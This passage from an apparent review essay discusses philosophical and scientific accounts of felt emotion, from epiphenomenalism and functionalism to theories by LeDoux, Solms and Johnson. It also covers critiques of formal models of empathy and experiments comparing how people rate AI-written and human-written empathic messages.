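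In the paper that introduced Mary, Jackson compared felt quality to the weight of a polar bear's coat. Selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats are heavy, so the bear carries a weight that does it no good. This explains how a useless feature could have evolved, but not why felt quality should match what is good for the animal, which was James's question.

The Stanford entry offers a better answer. The epiphenomenalist can say that the brain processes behind pleasantness and unpleasantness influence behaviour, so selection can attach the right processes to burns and food, and the feelings match because they depend on those processes. But this assumes that the process that makes an animal avoid fire is the one that feels bad. If the laws connecting brains and feelings were reversed, selection would have produced the same brains, and burns would feel pleasant. The epiphenomenalist has to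 accept the connection between avoidance and feeling bad as a brute fact.

James also has to assume, as a brute fact, that an unpleasant feeling pushes an animal away from its cause rather than toward it. Most people find that less puzzling, since unpleasantness seems to be a reason to avoid something.

### Whether feelings cause people's reports of them

Ben tells Ana that he is crushed. If the felt quality of his disappointment has no physical effects, as epiphenomenalism holds, it did not cause him to say this, because speaking is a physical event. It seems he would have said the same words if he had felt nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most powerful objection to epiphenomenalism, because it threatens Ben's knowledge of his own feelings. Epiphenomenalism also has an odd consequence for models of affect such as Rutledge's happiness equation, which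 predicts where people will move a cursor to rate their happiness. If the view is true, how their happiness feels never influences where they move the cursor.

William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, answers that Ben's words can convey knowledge of his feeling even if the feeling didn't cause them, as long as he would not have said them without it. A falling barometer warns of a storm even though the storm doesn't make it fall, because low air pressure causes both. Similarly, a single brain state could cause both Ben's disappointment and his remark.

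It is unclear how anyone could know that the remark and the feeling go together. We trust barometers because we can check their readings against the weather, but nobody has a second way to check Ben's feeling. Even his private belief that he is disappointed is, on this account, a brain state that the feeling did not cause. David Chalmers denies that knowledge of experience depends on causes. On his view, Ben is directly acquainted with his disappointment, which forms part of his belief about it. That may explain how Ben knows he is disappointed, but the feeling still has no influence on what he says to Ana.

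Philosophers still disagree about Robinson's answer. Strøm-Hansen (2021) defends it in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, while *Self-Stultification Objection* tries to shift the burden of proof back to Robinson. Baysan argues in *Rejecting Epiphobia* that epiphenomenalism is also compatible with our being agents.

How Ana knows what Ben feels is easier to explain than how he knows it himself. His brain is built like hers and the news would have disappointed her, so she can infer that he is disappointed without relying on what he says. The epiphenomenalist in the Stanford entry justifies belief in other minds this way, but the argument works only if Ana knows what she herself feels.

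Jackson eventually found this kind of problem decisive. By 1998 he had given up his conclusion about Mary, and he explained why in detail in *Mind and Illusion* (2003). When Mary sees red and exclaims that this is what it is like, her exclamation has physical causes. If the felt quality of red has no effects, it did not cause her impression of having learned something, so that impression is poor evidence for the quality. Jackson came to think that seeing red is a way of representing an object, and that Mary mistakes a new way of representing the world for a new fact. Other philosophers still accept the original argument, and his change of mind doesn't refute it. But it is awkward for them that Mary would say the same thing whether or not she had learned a non-physical fact.

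### Functionalism and the simulated storm

Functionalism removes both problems by denying that the feeling is anything more than its functional role. On this view, Ben's disappointment is whatever state in him results from failed hopes and leads him to complain, lose interest and apply elsewhere. It causes his report, because causing such reports is part of what makes it disappointment. James's coincidence also disappears, because a state that made animals seek out fire would not be pain.

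On the functionalist view, how a program uses a number also determines whether that number stands for something bad. Suppose a program records Ben's rejection as −8 and always chooses the action with the highest expected number. If a programmer reverses the sign of every number and makes the program choose the lowest, its behaviour won't change. The rejection is now +8, but it still counts against actions that might lead to it, so on this view the number still stands for something bad.

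Functionalism leaves open how much of a feeling's role a state must play to count as that feeling. The mood variable in Eldar and Niv's model has a better claim to be a mood than the output of the happiness equation, because it influences what happens next in the model. But neither variable has other effects that feelings have in people, such as making them cry or call a friend. A functionalist could reasonably deny that either program feels anything, without ruling out feelings in a machine whose states had many more of these effects.

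John Searle rejected functionalism. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone should expect a simulated mind to understand anything. He accused his opponents of confusing simulation with duplication. He thought a machine could have a mind only if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that running the right program would not give it those powers.

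A functionalist can agree that a simulated storm is not a storm, because soaking people's coats is part of a storm's role and the simulation doesn't do that. Dennett (1978) observes that a program can still generate thousands of storm histories for researchers to check for implausible results, and that writing the program exposes gaps in the theory. By contrast, a computer that simulates an adding machine really does add. The question is whether disappointment is more like addition, which depends only on how a system is organised, or more like rain, which also depends on what the system is made of. In his example, Searle assumes that it is like rain but does not prove it.

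More capable machines would not settle this. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) assumes a machine that has solved every problem of storing and retrieving information, because people who deny that machines can feel think their objection would still apply to it.

### The debate about robots' feelings

Philosophers had argued about such machines long before Searle. Paul Ziff started the debate in 1959 with a short paper, *The Feelings of Robots*. He argued that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and that robots are mechanisms, not living creatures, since a robot can break down but cannot die. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that this argument doesn't rely on any particular technology, so progress in robotics has not made it obsolete.

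J. J. C. Smart replied the same year. He doubted that only living things can have feelings, and he also doubted that a robot could not be alive. He suggested that if Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would have been artefacts, yet we would hardly conclude that they felt nothing.

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagined a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as human beings. When Oscar sees something red, he goes into an internal state that plays the role of our sensation of red. When he is in that state, a switch called flip-flop 72 is on. Oscar doesn't know this, just as most people don't know which of their neurons are firing. If robot scientists later discovered the switch, some robot philosophers would insist that the sensation can't be the switch, because a robot can know about the sensation without having heard of the switch.

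Putnam concluded that any system that has language and senses, and initially knows little about how it is built, would face a mind–body problem. This weakens some arguments for a non-physical felt quality, because robots would make the same arguments about themselves. It does not show that robots feel nothing, and Putnam did not claim it did.

Kurt Baier had objected that some felt qualities are painful in themselves. An engineer could reprogram a robot so that a state that used to make it act pleased now made it act hurt, but Baier could not conceive of someone else finding pleasure in a sensation exactly like one of his own unpleasant ones. Putnam replied that such reprogramming may be impossible if the state involves the organisation of the whole brain. He also said he found no intrinsically pleasant or painful qualities when he examined his own experience, a claim readers can check only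 by examining theirs.

Putnam thought that no argument on either side succeeded. He compared us to robots who build their own machines and wonder whether those machines are conscious. We would think that the robots already had all the information they needed and were asking about a property they had no reason to believe in. He inferred that the question of whether the robot Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", namely whether to treat robots as members of our linguistic community. Putnam preferred to include them, since he thought excluding them for being made of hard parts would be as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

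This proposal is weakest in the case of pain. If Oscar's pain has a felt quality, our decision to call him a machine will not make it hurt less. Putnam would answer that this assumes a property he saw no reason to believe in. But most people are certain that their own pain has this property, and they would not accept that a neighbour's pain depended on other people's decision. Rogers Albritton, who commented on Putnam's paper, thought him "too ready to give robots the vote".

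Noah Khan revisits this debate to ask whether machines can do emotional labour, the work of managing feelings as part of a job such as teaching. Downes (2026) reports in *Can Machines Perform Emotional Labor in Education?* that Khan distinguishes three disputes. Ziff, Smart and Putnam disagreed about whether only organisms can feel, or whether physical or behavioural organisation is enough. Paul Weiss, Michael Scriven and Arthur Danto disagreed about what would justify attributing feelings to a machine. Michael Dyer, Ortony's group and Michael Arbib disagreed about whether a program that starts from cognition captures emotion or leaves out bodily processes that are part of it. Downes recommends Khan's article but disagrees with its conclusion.

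Scriven suggested building a robot that could not lie and then asking it whether it had feelings. A truthful robot could still be mistaken about itself. If epiphenomenalism is true, its answer would have the same causes whether or not it felt anything, though the same is true of Ben's answer.

### Cognitive and affective theories of feeling

According to functionalism, any state that plays the right role is a feeling, but the theory does not specify that role. The neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Mark Solms give nearly opposite accounts of it.

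In *A Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness* (2017), LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown argue that fear is a cognitive state. When Ana almost steps on a snake, circuits below the cortex make her freeze and raise her heart rate. She feels afraid only when networks in the cortex also represent what is happening as a danger to her, using her memories and her concept of fear. LeDoux and Brown call this a higher-order state because it represents other states of the brain. They think the same networks make people conscious of colours and sounds, so emotions need no special system.

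Their evidence includes people whose bodies react to threatening pictures they don't report seeing, and patients who can still feel fear despite damage to the amygdala, an important part of the threat circuits. The reaction and the feeling can evidently occur separately. But the experimenters identify the feeling by asking people to report it, and reporting requires the kind of self-representation that, according to the theory, produces the feeling. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a person or animal that feels fear but can't represent it from one that feels nothing.

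Solms argues in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019) that affect is felt by its nature, so an unfelt feeling is a contradiction, whereas seeing can happen without consciousness. He places the source of affect in the upper brainstem, which regulates the body's needs. Children born with almost no cortex smile and cry at appropriate moments, and very small injuries to the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma. However, those children can't say what they feel, and the coma might only show that the brainstem activates other regions where feelings occur.

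In Winkielman and Berridge's experiment, thirsty people drank more after being shown happy faces they did not notice. LeDoux and Brown can say that the faces set off an affective process that the participants did not feel. Solms has to say either that the participants briefly felt something they failed to report, or that their reaction was not affect. The amount they drank is consistent with both accounts.

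Brain injuries provide a somewhat better test. LeDoux and Brown would be right if damage to the cortical networks for self-representation removed people's feelings but left their bodily reactions, while Solms would have the better case if feelings survived. Damasio and his colleagues described a patient who had lost the insula on both sides and still reported pain, pleasure and other feelings. This counts against theories that place all feeling in the insula, but LeDoux and Brown rely mainly on the prefrontal cortex, so the case doesn't decide between them and Solms.

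A modeller would also have to build different things under each theory. A program based on LeDoux and Brown's theory would need states that represent its reactions as its own. A program based on Solms's theory would need to stay within certain limits to survive, but it might not need any concept of itself.

### Free energy as a theory of felt quality

Solms and Friston set out a formal version in *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (2018). They derive how a system must adjust its actions, its beliefs and its confidence in those beliefs to keep its free energy low. They propose that the system feels the changes as pleasant or unpleasant, much as in Joffily and Coricelli's account. The equations do not imply this, because they would describe the same adjustments in a system that felt nothing.

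Solms thinks that feelings such as thirst and hunger differ in quality because an animal has to keep its needs apart. It could not decide what to do from a single total. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, for example, a drive of about 22.6 could mean that an animal is 4 units short of water and 4 short of food, or about 4.8 units short of water alone. This argument shows that an animal must be able to distinguish its needs. But a program can do that by storing two numbers under different names, and that alone is no reason to think that the program is thirsty.

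People's ratings of their feelings can test the theory's claims about valence. The candidate who is delighted by a thick envelope is already a problem for the simplest version of the theory. Building an artificial agent that regulates itself in this way would test whether the mechanism works, but not whether the agent feels anything, since an agent without feelings that followed the same equations would also pass.

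### The Symmetry Theory of Valence

Michael Johnson's Symmetry Theory of Valence, proposed in *Principia Qualia* (2016), is an attempt to derive how pleasant an experience is from a mathematical description of it. Johnson started from integrated information theory, in which Giulio Tononi and colleagues try to assign to any conscious system a mathematical structure that corresponds exactly to its experience. He reasoned that if such a structure exists, it must somehow represent how pleasant the experience is. He proposed that the more symmetrical the structure is, the more pleasant the experience.

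A complete representation would therefore include valence, but the idea that valence is symmetry is a conjecture, and other properties of the structure might represent valence equally well. Nobody can compute the structure for a human brain, so researchers need a substitute they can measure. Johnson's colleague Andrés Gómez Emilsson suggested using a method by Selen Atasoy to break brain activity down into natural resonances, then calculating how consonant these are with each other.

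Musical tones show how consonance relates to symmetry. Waves of 200 and 300 hertz, which are consonant, together form a pattern that repeats every hundredth of a second, while waves of 200 and 290 hertz take a tenth of a second. The consonant pair is more symmetrical in the sense that its pattern looks the same after a shorter shift in time.

The obvious test is to scan people while they are in pain and while they are content, and see whether consonance follows their ratings. Critics asked for such evidence in 2021 and complained that they got none. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because pain also changes breathing, attention and muscle tension, any of which might alter the resonances. A negative result might not refute the theory, since its defenders could blame the use of consonance as a substitute measure. The claim that symmetry is pleasure will remain very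 hard to test until someone can calculate the structure itself.

### Structuralism and the two ends of the scale

Structuralists make a more modest claim about what a formula can describe. They characterise an experience by its relations to other experiences, especially its similarity to them. Orange, for example, is the colour close to red and yellow and far from blue. James Russell applied this method to affect in 1980. He used people's judgements of 28 emotion words to derive a map in which similar words lie close together. The words formed a rough circle, with valence along one axis and arousal along the other.

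Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Hayato Saigo have used category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them, to make structuralism more precise. The Yoneda lemma implies that an object's relations to all the others determine it completely, except for differences that don't affect those relations. The theorem is proven, but applying it to feelings requires assuming that experiences form the right kind of structure and that there is nothing more to an experience than its relations.

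Unlike the Symmetry Theory, this approach has produced experiments. Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues asked people to judge the similarity of 93 colours. They then used an algorithm to match one group's map of these similarities to another's, using only the distances between unlabelled colours. The maps of people with typical colour vision matched each other well, but they did not match those of colour-blind people. Researchers could do the same with emotions, for example to test whether grief occupies the same place among the feelings of two groups.

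A similarity map, however, can lose an essential part of affect: whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. If great pain is at −8, a neutral state at 0 and great pleasure at 8, then pain and pleasure are each 8 from neutral and 16 from each other. Swapping them leaves every distance the same, so we cannot tell from the distances which end is pleasant. Real feelings may be less symmetrical. If the worst pain is at −10, it is 10 from neutral while pleasure is 8, and an algorithm could distinguish the two ends. But it could identify only which end is farther from neutral, and being farther away does not make a feeling bad.

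A structuralist can fix this by adding relations other than similarity, such as which of two states people would leave for the other. The map would then identify pain as the end that people try to get away from. But trying to get away from pain is part of its functional role, so structuralism would depend on functionalism for the part that matters most for affect. The neuroscientist who had never felt pain could learn from the completed map that a burn is worse than an itch and that people will give up a lot to stop it. If there is more to pain than this, she would still have to feel pain to learn what it is.

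## What critics say formal models miss about empathy between people

A neuroscientist who has never felt pain is missing something about one person's experience. Other critics think formal models miss what happens between two people when one empathises with the other. Some say modellers have left out a variable, others that the mathematics has the wrong form, and others that even a perfect model of empathy would not give anyone empathy.

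### Seeing grief in a face

The models of Ana's task treat Ben's feeling as hidden, so she has to infer it from evidence. Early in the twentieth century, the philosophers Max Scheler and Edith Stein argued that we often see what others feel. In their view, when Ben is in tears, Ana sees grief in his face without first seeing a wet, twisted face and concluding that he is sad. Both also criticised Lipps's theory of inner imitation, as Zahavi recounts in *Empathy and Interpersonal Understanding*.

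Dan Zahavi defends a version of this view in *Empathy and direct social perception*. Ana's understanding is direct if Ben's feeling is the first thing she is aware of and she experiences it as present. If she finds a torn-up letter and reasons that he must be upset, her understanding is indirect. Zahavi doesn't claim that we can see everything in another person's mind or that we are never fooled.

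The philosopher Pierre Jacob objects that seeing a person's face is often not enough to know what they feel. An observer may need to know the situation to tell disgust from pain, for example. Zahavi replies that perception can be direct and still depend on knowledge. An experienced wine taster detects flavours that a novice misses, but she tastes them rather than inferring them.

Jacob also poses a dilemma. If Ben's tears are his grief, the view amounts to behaviourism, which reduces feelings to behaviour. If they are only an effect of his grief, Ana sees the effect and not the grief. Zahavi answers that expression is part of many emotions but not the whole of them. A poker player's twitching eye may be only a sign of his nerves, but it would be odd to describe a scream on the operating table as separate from the patient's pain. He adds that expressing a feeling may change it. If so, a model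 in which grief causes tears but tears have no effect on grief is incomplete, though a modeller can add that effect.

Modellers also reply, more generally, that perception can itself be computed. People see depth without noticing that their brains compare the images from their two eyes. Ana's brain might likewise combine Ben's expression with what she knows about the letter, and she would be aware only of the result. Jacob makes this point about simulation, which he thinks happens below awareness. Zahavi says his own argument concerns deliberate, conscious simulation, so the two positions are compatible. According to *Direct perception and simulation*, Stein described empathy as a process that combines elements of both approaches, so she may not have been a pure defender of direct perception.

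Two of Zahavi's other points are harder for modellers to dismiss. He distinguishes working out what someone feels from recognising that they have a mind. Ana never wonders whether Ben has a mind, and she is more certain that he does than she is of any guess about his mood. Inverse planning assumes that Ben has a mind, because every hypothesis it tests includes beliefs and desires for him. It therefore leaves out Ana's recognition of his mind, though this omission makes no difference to predictions about Ben.

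Jacob's definition of empathy requires two people to have similar feelings. If Ana feels sad for Ben when he is afraid, that is sympathy, but if he is sad, the same attitude apparently counts as empathy. A researcher who measures sharing by how closely two people's ratings match could therefore mistake concern for sharing.

### Coordination between bodies

Some critics think modellers have started with the wrong unit, because they model one person and treat the other as evidence for the first to interpret. According to the AUA Center for Ethics in Public Affairs' announcement of an October 2026 seminar, the philosopher Anthony Chemero holds that empathy is rooted in the bodily coordination of living beings, which language models lack. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2007 that people partly create their understanding of each other through interaction. They use the example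 of two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Neither intends this, and we can't explain it by looking at only one of them.

Coordination, however, has equations too. Scott Kelso asked people to wag their two index fingers in opposite directions and gradually speed up. At a certain speed, the fingers switched to moving together. In 1985, Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with the equation

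dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here φ, the relative phase, measures how far one movement is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° when the two move together and 180° when they do exactly the opposite. The left side is the rate at which φ changes. The positive numbers a and b describe how strongly the movements influence each other, and b shrinks relative to a as the movements get faster.

Later experiments found the same switch between two people who swung their legs while watching each other. Suppose Ana and Ben are in rocking chairs, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. If they start less than 120° apart, φ falls until they rock together. If they start further apart than that, φ rises until they rock in opposition. Opposition is stable only when b is more than a quarter of a, so if they speed up until b is 0.2, the slightest disturbance will bring them into step.

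The equation gives the critics part of what they want because it includes relative phase, a variable that describes the pair and not either person alone. No model of Ana's inferences contains that variable.

But the formula has no term for the letter or for what Ana understands. It would be the same if she and Ben were rocking in friendly silence or ignoring each other after a quarrel. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can also synchronize. Coordination can't be necessary for every case of empathy either, since Ana can feel sorry for Ben when she hears the news before he does. Defenders could answer that she learned to do this through earlier encounters, which is plausible but doesn't make this a case of coordination.

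The equation also does not represent how one person's response affects what the other reveals. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) cites studies of what patients tell their doctors. At first, patients tend only to hint at their worries, for instance by saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back. They say more if they sense that the doctor is responding to the emotion.

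A model that treats the observer as a spectator leaves out how the observer's own responses partly determine what evidence they get. If Ana only watches, she may never find out that Ben wanted the job to be near his sick father, but he might tell her if she responds well to a hint. A modeller could represent this by making the probability of Ben's next remark depend on Ana's last one, which would again add a variable.

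### Whether kindness has a formula

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, questions whether any set of rules could capture what a kind person knows. He describes her as reliably sensitive to what situations require. If she tried to write down what she knows as rules, she would meet cases where following them mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though she had not changed her mind. Suppose Ana's rule is to visit friends who have had bad news. Ben may want to be alone, so she adds an exception for people who say they do. But some people say this because they don't want to be a burden, so the exception would sometimes be wrong too.

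Kindness also takes more than a tendency to spare people's feelings. McDowell points out that sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right, not that someone else will be upset. If Ana sat on the hiring panel, her concern for Ben would have to give way to the other candidates' right to a fair decision. A kind person needs a sense of fairness to recognise such cases, and a concern weight estimated from choices between money and shocks would not include it.

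McDowell's main example is someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Both the party and the friend could give her a reason to act, but she goes to her friend because the friend's trouble stands out for her as the fact that matters. McDowell denies that she must be applying a ranking of concerns that she could have stated in advance.

He also denies that she weighs the party against the friend. In his terms, the friend's need silences the attraction of the party, so in this situation it gives her no reason to stay. The model with a concern weight, by contrast, always compares Ana's loss with Ben's gain. Raising λ makes her more likely to visit him, but if λ is below 1, a good enough party would still keep her away.

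A modeller can change the form of the equation, for example by setting the party's value to 0 whenever a friend is in serious trouble. This reproduces silencing, but the model then needs a definition of serious trouble and a way to determine whether the rule still applies if the party is her sister's wedding. McDowell thinks no set of rules can settle such questions.

One reply is that learned models don't need explicit rules. Researchers could train a neural network on thousands of situations, together with the judgements of people they consider kind. This resembles McDowell's account of moral education, in which pupils see a few examples, hear some discussion of why each was the thing to do, and can then go on to new cases. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that they must have guessed a universal formula.

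McDowell attacks only the idea that a kind person's views fit into general principles from which she could deduce what to do. A trained network is a formula in one sense, since it turns a description into a verdict by fixed arithmetic, and if it always agreed with kind people, their judgements would be computable. But a billion numerical weights are not a principle of the sort McDowell rejects, and nobody could cite them as a reason for visiting Ben. His argument could therefore be right even if a network reproduced kind people's judgements.

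The reply is less successful against another part of McDowell's argument, which he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes the correct series up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. His earlier answers fit both the intended rule and his own, and any finite set of examples leaves room for such surprises. McDowell thinks our confidence that others will go on as we do rests on a shared human life, including what people find similar, funny or outrageous. He does not take the example as a reason to worry about one another.

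A network does not automatically share that life, so its success on 10,000 test cases is weaker evidence about the next case than a person's similar success would be. The network may still get the next case right. McDowell accepts that understanding a physical mechanism can give scientific grounds for expecting certain behaviour, and engineers who understood the network well might have such grounds. But to decide whether its verdict in a new case was kind, they would still have to ask people who can recognise kindness.

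Some philosophers are unconvinced by complaints about mechanical ethics. *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "algorithmic" procedures as a familiar rhetorical trope. A defender of rules could also say that rules state reasons, such as a friend's distress, that other reasons can outweigh. Exceptions would then be less of a problem for rules, but this doesn't explain how to weigh the reasons.

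### Having something at stake

A model might have every variable in the right form and still not care what happens to Ben, or to itself. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) say that AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. A living body has to keep its internal state within limits or it dies, and feelings express how well it is doing. In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) likewise objects that the tasks designers set for AI have no relevance for the system that performs them.

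Man and Damasio offer engineers a plan as well as an objection. They propose building robots from soft, damageable materials that can sense their own condition, and they think such machines might have equivalents of feelings. *Mind the matter* quotes their paradoxical advice to begin by "introducing vulnerability" instead of adding armour.

Homeostatic models already represent bodily needs, which raises the question of whether anything is at stake for the program itself. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an animal may be 4 units short of water. The shortage is bad for the simulated animal, but the computer would run just as well if the number rose to 400.

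Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, come closer to giving a model a real stake in what it processes. Their network classifies images, such as handwritten digits, and the digits can raise or lower its learning rate. If the rate fell from 0.4 to 0.04, for example, the network would correct only a tenth as much of each error. The images it classifies can therefore damage its ability to learn. These networks adapted better when the correct labels changed over time, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

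That result is about adaptability, not feeling. The researchers can restore the network from a copy, so its losses are never final, but that can't be the whole difference between it and a person. A headache matters to a person even when they will recover completely. A car can break down for good and has a warning light for low oil, but few people think it cares whether it breaks down. A body that can fail may be necessary for feeling, but it does not seem to be enough. *Probing for consciousness in machines*, which looks for precursors of consciousness in agents based on Damasio's theory, describes any it finds only as simulations or functional analogues.

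Even if a vulnerable robot had feelings, they would at first give it a reason to look after itself. For empathic concern, Ana must care about what is at stake for Ben, even though his letter doesn't endanger her own body. Man and Damasio's proposal might supply the feeling that a model lacks, but something else would have to direct that feeling towards other people.

### The value of being understood

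Olivia Bailey (2022), in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, argues that empathy gives people a kind of understanding they can't get any other way. She calls it humane understanding and defines it as directly apprehending the intelligibility of another person's emotions. Ana might know from the figures that Ben's disappointment is −8, just as she might know that a colleague is terrified of moths. But to understand Ben humanely, she has to feel some emotion as she imagines his situation from his perspective, so that his reaction makes sense to her.

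Bailey thinks that being understood in this way is valuable to Ben apart from its results. This is hard to test because people who feel understood usually also feel better. Suppose Ben got equally comforting messages from two friends, one who understood him and one who had copied her message from a list. If he still preferred the first message after learning that both had comforted him equally, that would show that he wants to be understood as well as comforted, though not that Bailey is right about why being understood is good.

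An appraisal program can list what made Ben's reaction understandable: he wanted the job, expected to get it and can't change the decision. The list might help Ana to imagine his reaction. But if Bailey is right, understanding the list is not yet humane understanding, however many entries are added. Heidi Maibom's emphasis on taking up another person's perspective raises a similar doubt. One question in the AUA announcement is whether AI can occupy what Maibom calls "the space between" self and other. One reason to doubt that it can is that a program with nothing at stake may have no perspective of its own to start from.

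Human imagination also has limits, an issue Bailey herself raises in *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist's imagination*. If Ana is so unlike Ben that she can't imagine caring about the job, a good model might predict his feelings better than she does, but neither Ana nor the model would understand him humanely.

Montemayor and colleagues apply similar points to medicine. Patients who trust their doctors tell them more and are more likely to follow treatment, and a major source of that trust is the impression that the doctor is genuinely worried when they mention something worrying. Cancer patients who sense empathy when they hear their diagnosis also cope better. In all these cases, the benefit depends on what the patient perceives in the doctor at that moment, not on how well the doctor can predict people.

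These critics conclude that empathic AI is either impossible or unethical. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, but say it can only apply rules to cases, whereas empathy is attention to a particular person, guided by emotional resonance and a wish to help. Surprisingly, they also say that empathy requires no special felt quality in the person who gives it. This makes impossibility harder to prove, because if attention and motivation are what matter, a functionalist will ask why a machine could not have both. The critics' answer relies on the claim that AI must work from rules or inferences, which is doubtful for learned models and needs more argument than they give it.

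Montemayor and colleagues' ethical argument doesn't depend on this. They argue that deceiving a patient about who is listening is disrespectful, even if it comforts the patient. They accept that patients who know they are using a program may find it helps them reflect, like a smart journal. But they object to calling it empathy, because hospitals short of money might then expect less empathy from their staff.

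Other writers disagree about what standard to apply to AI. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* holds that chatbots lack something more basic than empathy, the mutual recognition that patients are entitled to expect. *In praise of empathic AI* sets aside whether the empathy is real and discusses when expressions of it help. These positions are compatible if they concern different things people want from a doctor.

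### Empathy that costs something

The psychologist Anat Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, adds that human empathy is demanding and limited. When Ana chooses to empathize with Ben, she shows him that he matters to her. In a talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Perry called empathy a "costly signal" and reported experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted trust and support. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that genuine empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, but less so when empathy takes little effort or is automated.

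This argument is easy to formalise. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana cares about him. He also thinks a caring friend would write him a long letter by hand 80% of the time, and an indifferent one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, receiving the letter raises the probability that she cares to 0.4/0.45, or about 89%. If a program can write the same letter, word for word, in a second, he might expect it from 95% of caring friends and 70% of indifferent ones. The probability then rises only to about 58%.

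A model can explain why effort matters, but the explanation doesn't give Ben anyone who supports him. A program that sends him a million letters gives up nothing for him, even if it has a variable called "effort".

The calculation also suggests that effort matters less than Perry's phrase implies. Suppose Ana is so warm that writing to a friend in trouble takes her no effort, and Ben knows that people who care as she does always write. If indifferent people still write only 10% of the time, her letter raises the probability that she cares to about 0.91, slightly more than before. The letter is good evidence because someone who didn't care would probably not have written it.

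## Empathic language and emotion representations in AI systems

A language model can write Ben a long, sympathetic letter in seconds, but nobody has shown that it feels anything. People's reactions to such letters help show which benefits of empathy come from the words and which depend on believing that someone cares. Researchers have also looked inside a model for states that function like emotions, and psychologists and philosophers dispute the findings.

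### Ratings of empathic text

Readers often rate language models' messages as more empathetic than people's. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment in which medical professionals compared doctors' and AI answers to questions from an internet forum, without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and also rated the AI's answers as more empathetic. The doctors were writing to strangers on a forum, so they may have kept their answers short.

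*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. People rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when trained crisis responders had written the human replies and even when participants knew which replies came from AI. In two experiments by Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), with 641 and 500 participants, AI relationship advice scored higher than human advice on overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, which is close to empathic concern.

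Ovsyannikova's participants judged replies to other people's experiences, but Wenger and colleagues describe a study in which participants wrote about a difficult situation of their own and received a reply. The AI's replies made them feel more heard and better understood than the human replies did, so feeling heard, at least for a moment, does not seem to require a listener with feelings.

### Knowing who wrote the message

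Researchers can separate the effect of the words from the effect of the author by giving people the same text and changing only the stated author. Rubin and colleagues (2025) did this in nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, which Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* summarises. Language models wrote all the replies, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), but people found them more supportive and more emotionally satisfying when they believed a person had written them.

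The size of this penalty depended on the kind of empathy. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute explains that participants rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but rated replies that emphasised shared feeling or care higher when they thought a person had written them. They seem to have accepted that a program could understand them, but not that it could share their feelings or care about them. In research that Wenger and colleagues review, people found even replies labelled as human less empathetic the more they suspected that the author had used AI to edit them.

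*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also reports that the AI's wording raises ratings while the AI label lowers them. Suppose the wording adds 0.8 points on a seven-point scale and the label subtracts 0.3. An AI reply labelled as AI would then score 0.5 points higher than a human reply, but 0.3 points lower than the same AI text labelled as human. Ovsyannikova's experiments showed the first pattern, and Rubin's showed the second.

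### Choosing between a person and a program

In most of these experiments the researchers decided whose message people would read, but Wenger and colleagues let participants choose. Participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "human" or a deck marked "AI", received a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. The four studies had 691 participants in all, according to the preprint, *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*.

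*The AI empathy paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, reports that participants chose to receive replies from a human rather than an AI 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as better and more effective at making them feel heard. The fourth study used participants' own experiences instead of imagined ones.

The preference for people is modest, but the design of the first three studies probably understates it. The humans in those studies had written their replies in advance for an imaginary reader. In the first study, five undergraduate research assistants wrote 40 replies each. No one was therefore paying attention to the participants who chose the human deck, and attention is much of what people want from a friend. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says results might differ for empathy from a romantic partner, and Cameron suggests that people may accept clumsier empathy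 from someone who knows them well.

The ratings may also favour AI, because participants rated only the replies they had chosen to read and may have chosen AI mainly when they expected to like its answer. The AI replies in the first study came from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Better models might write better replies, but that alone would not make people want replies from a program.

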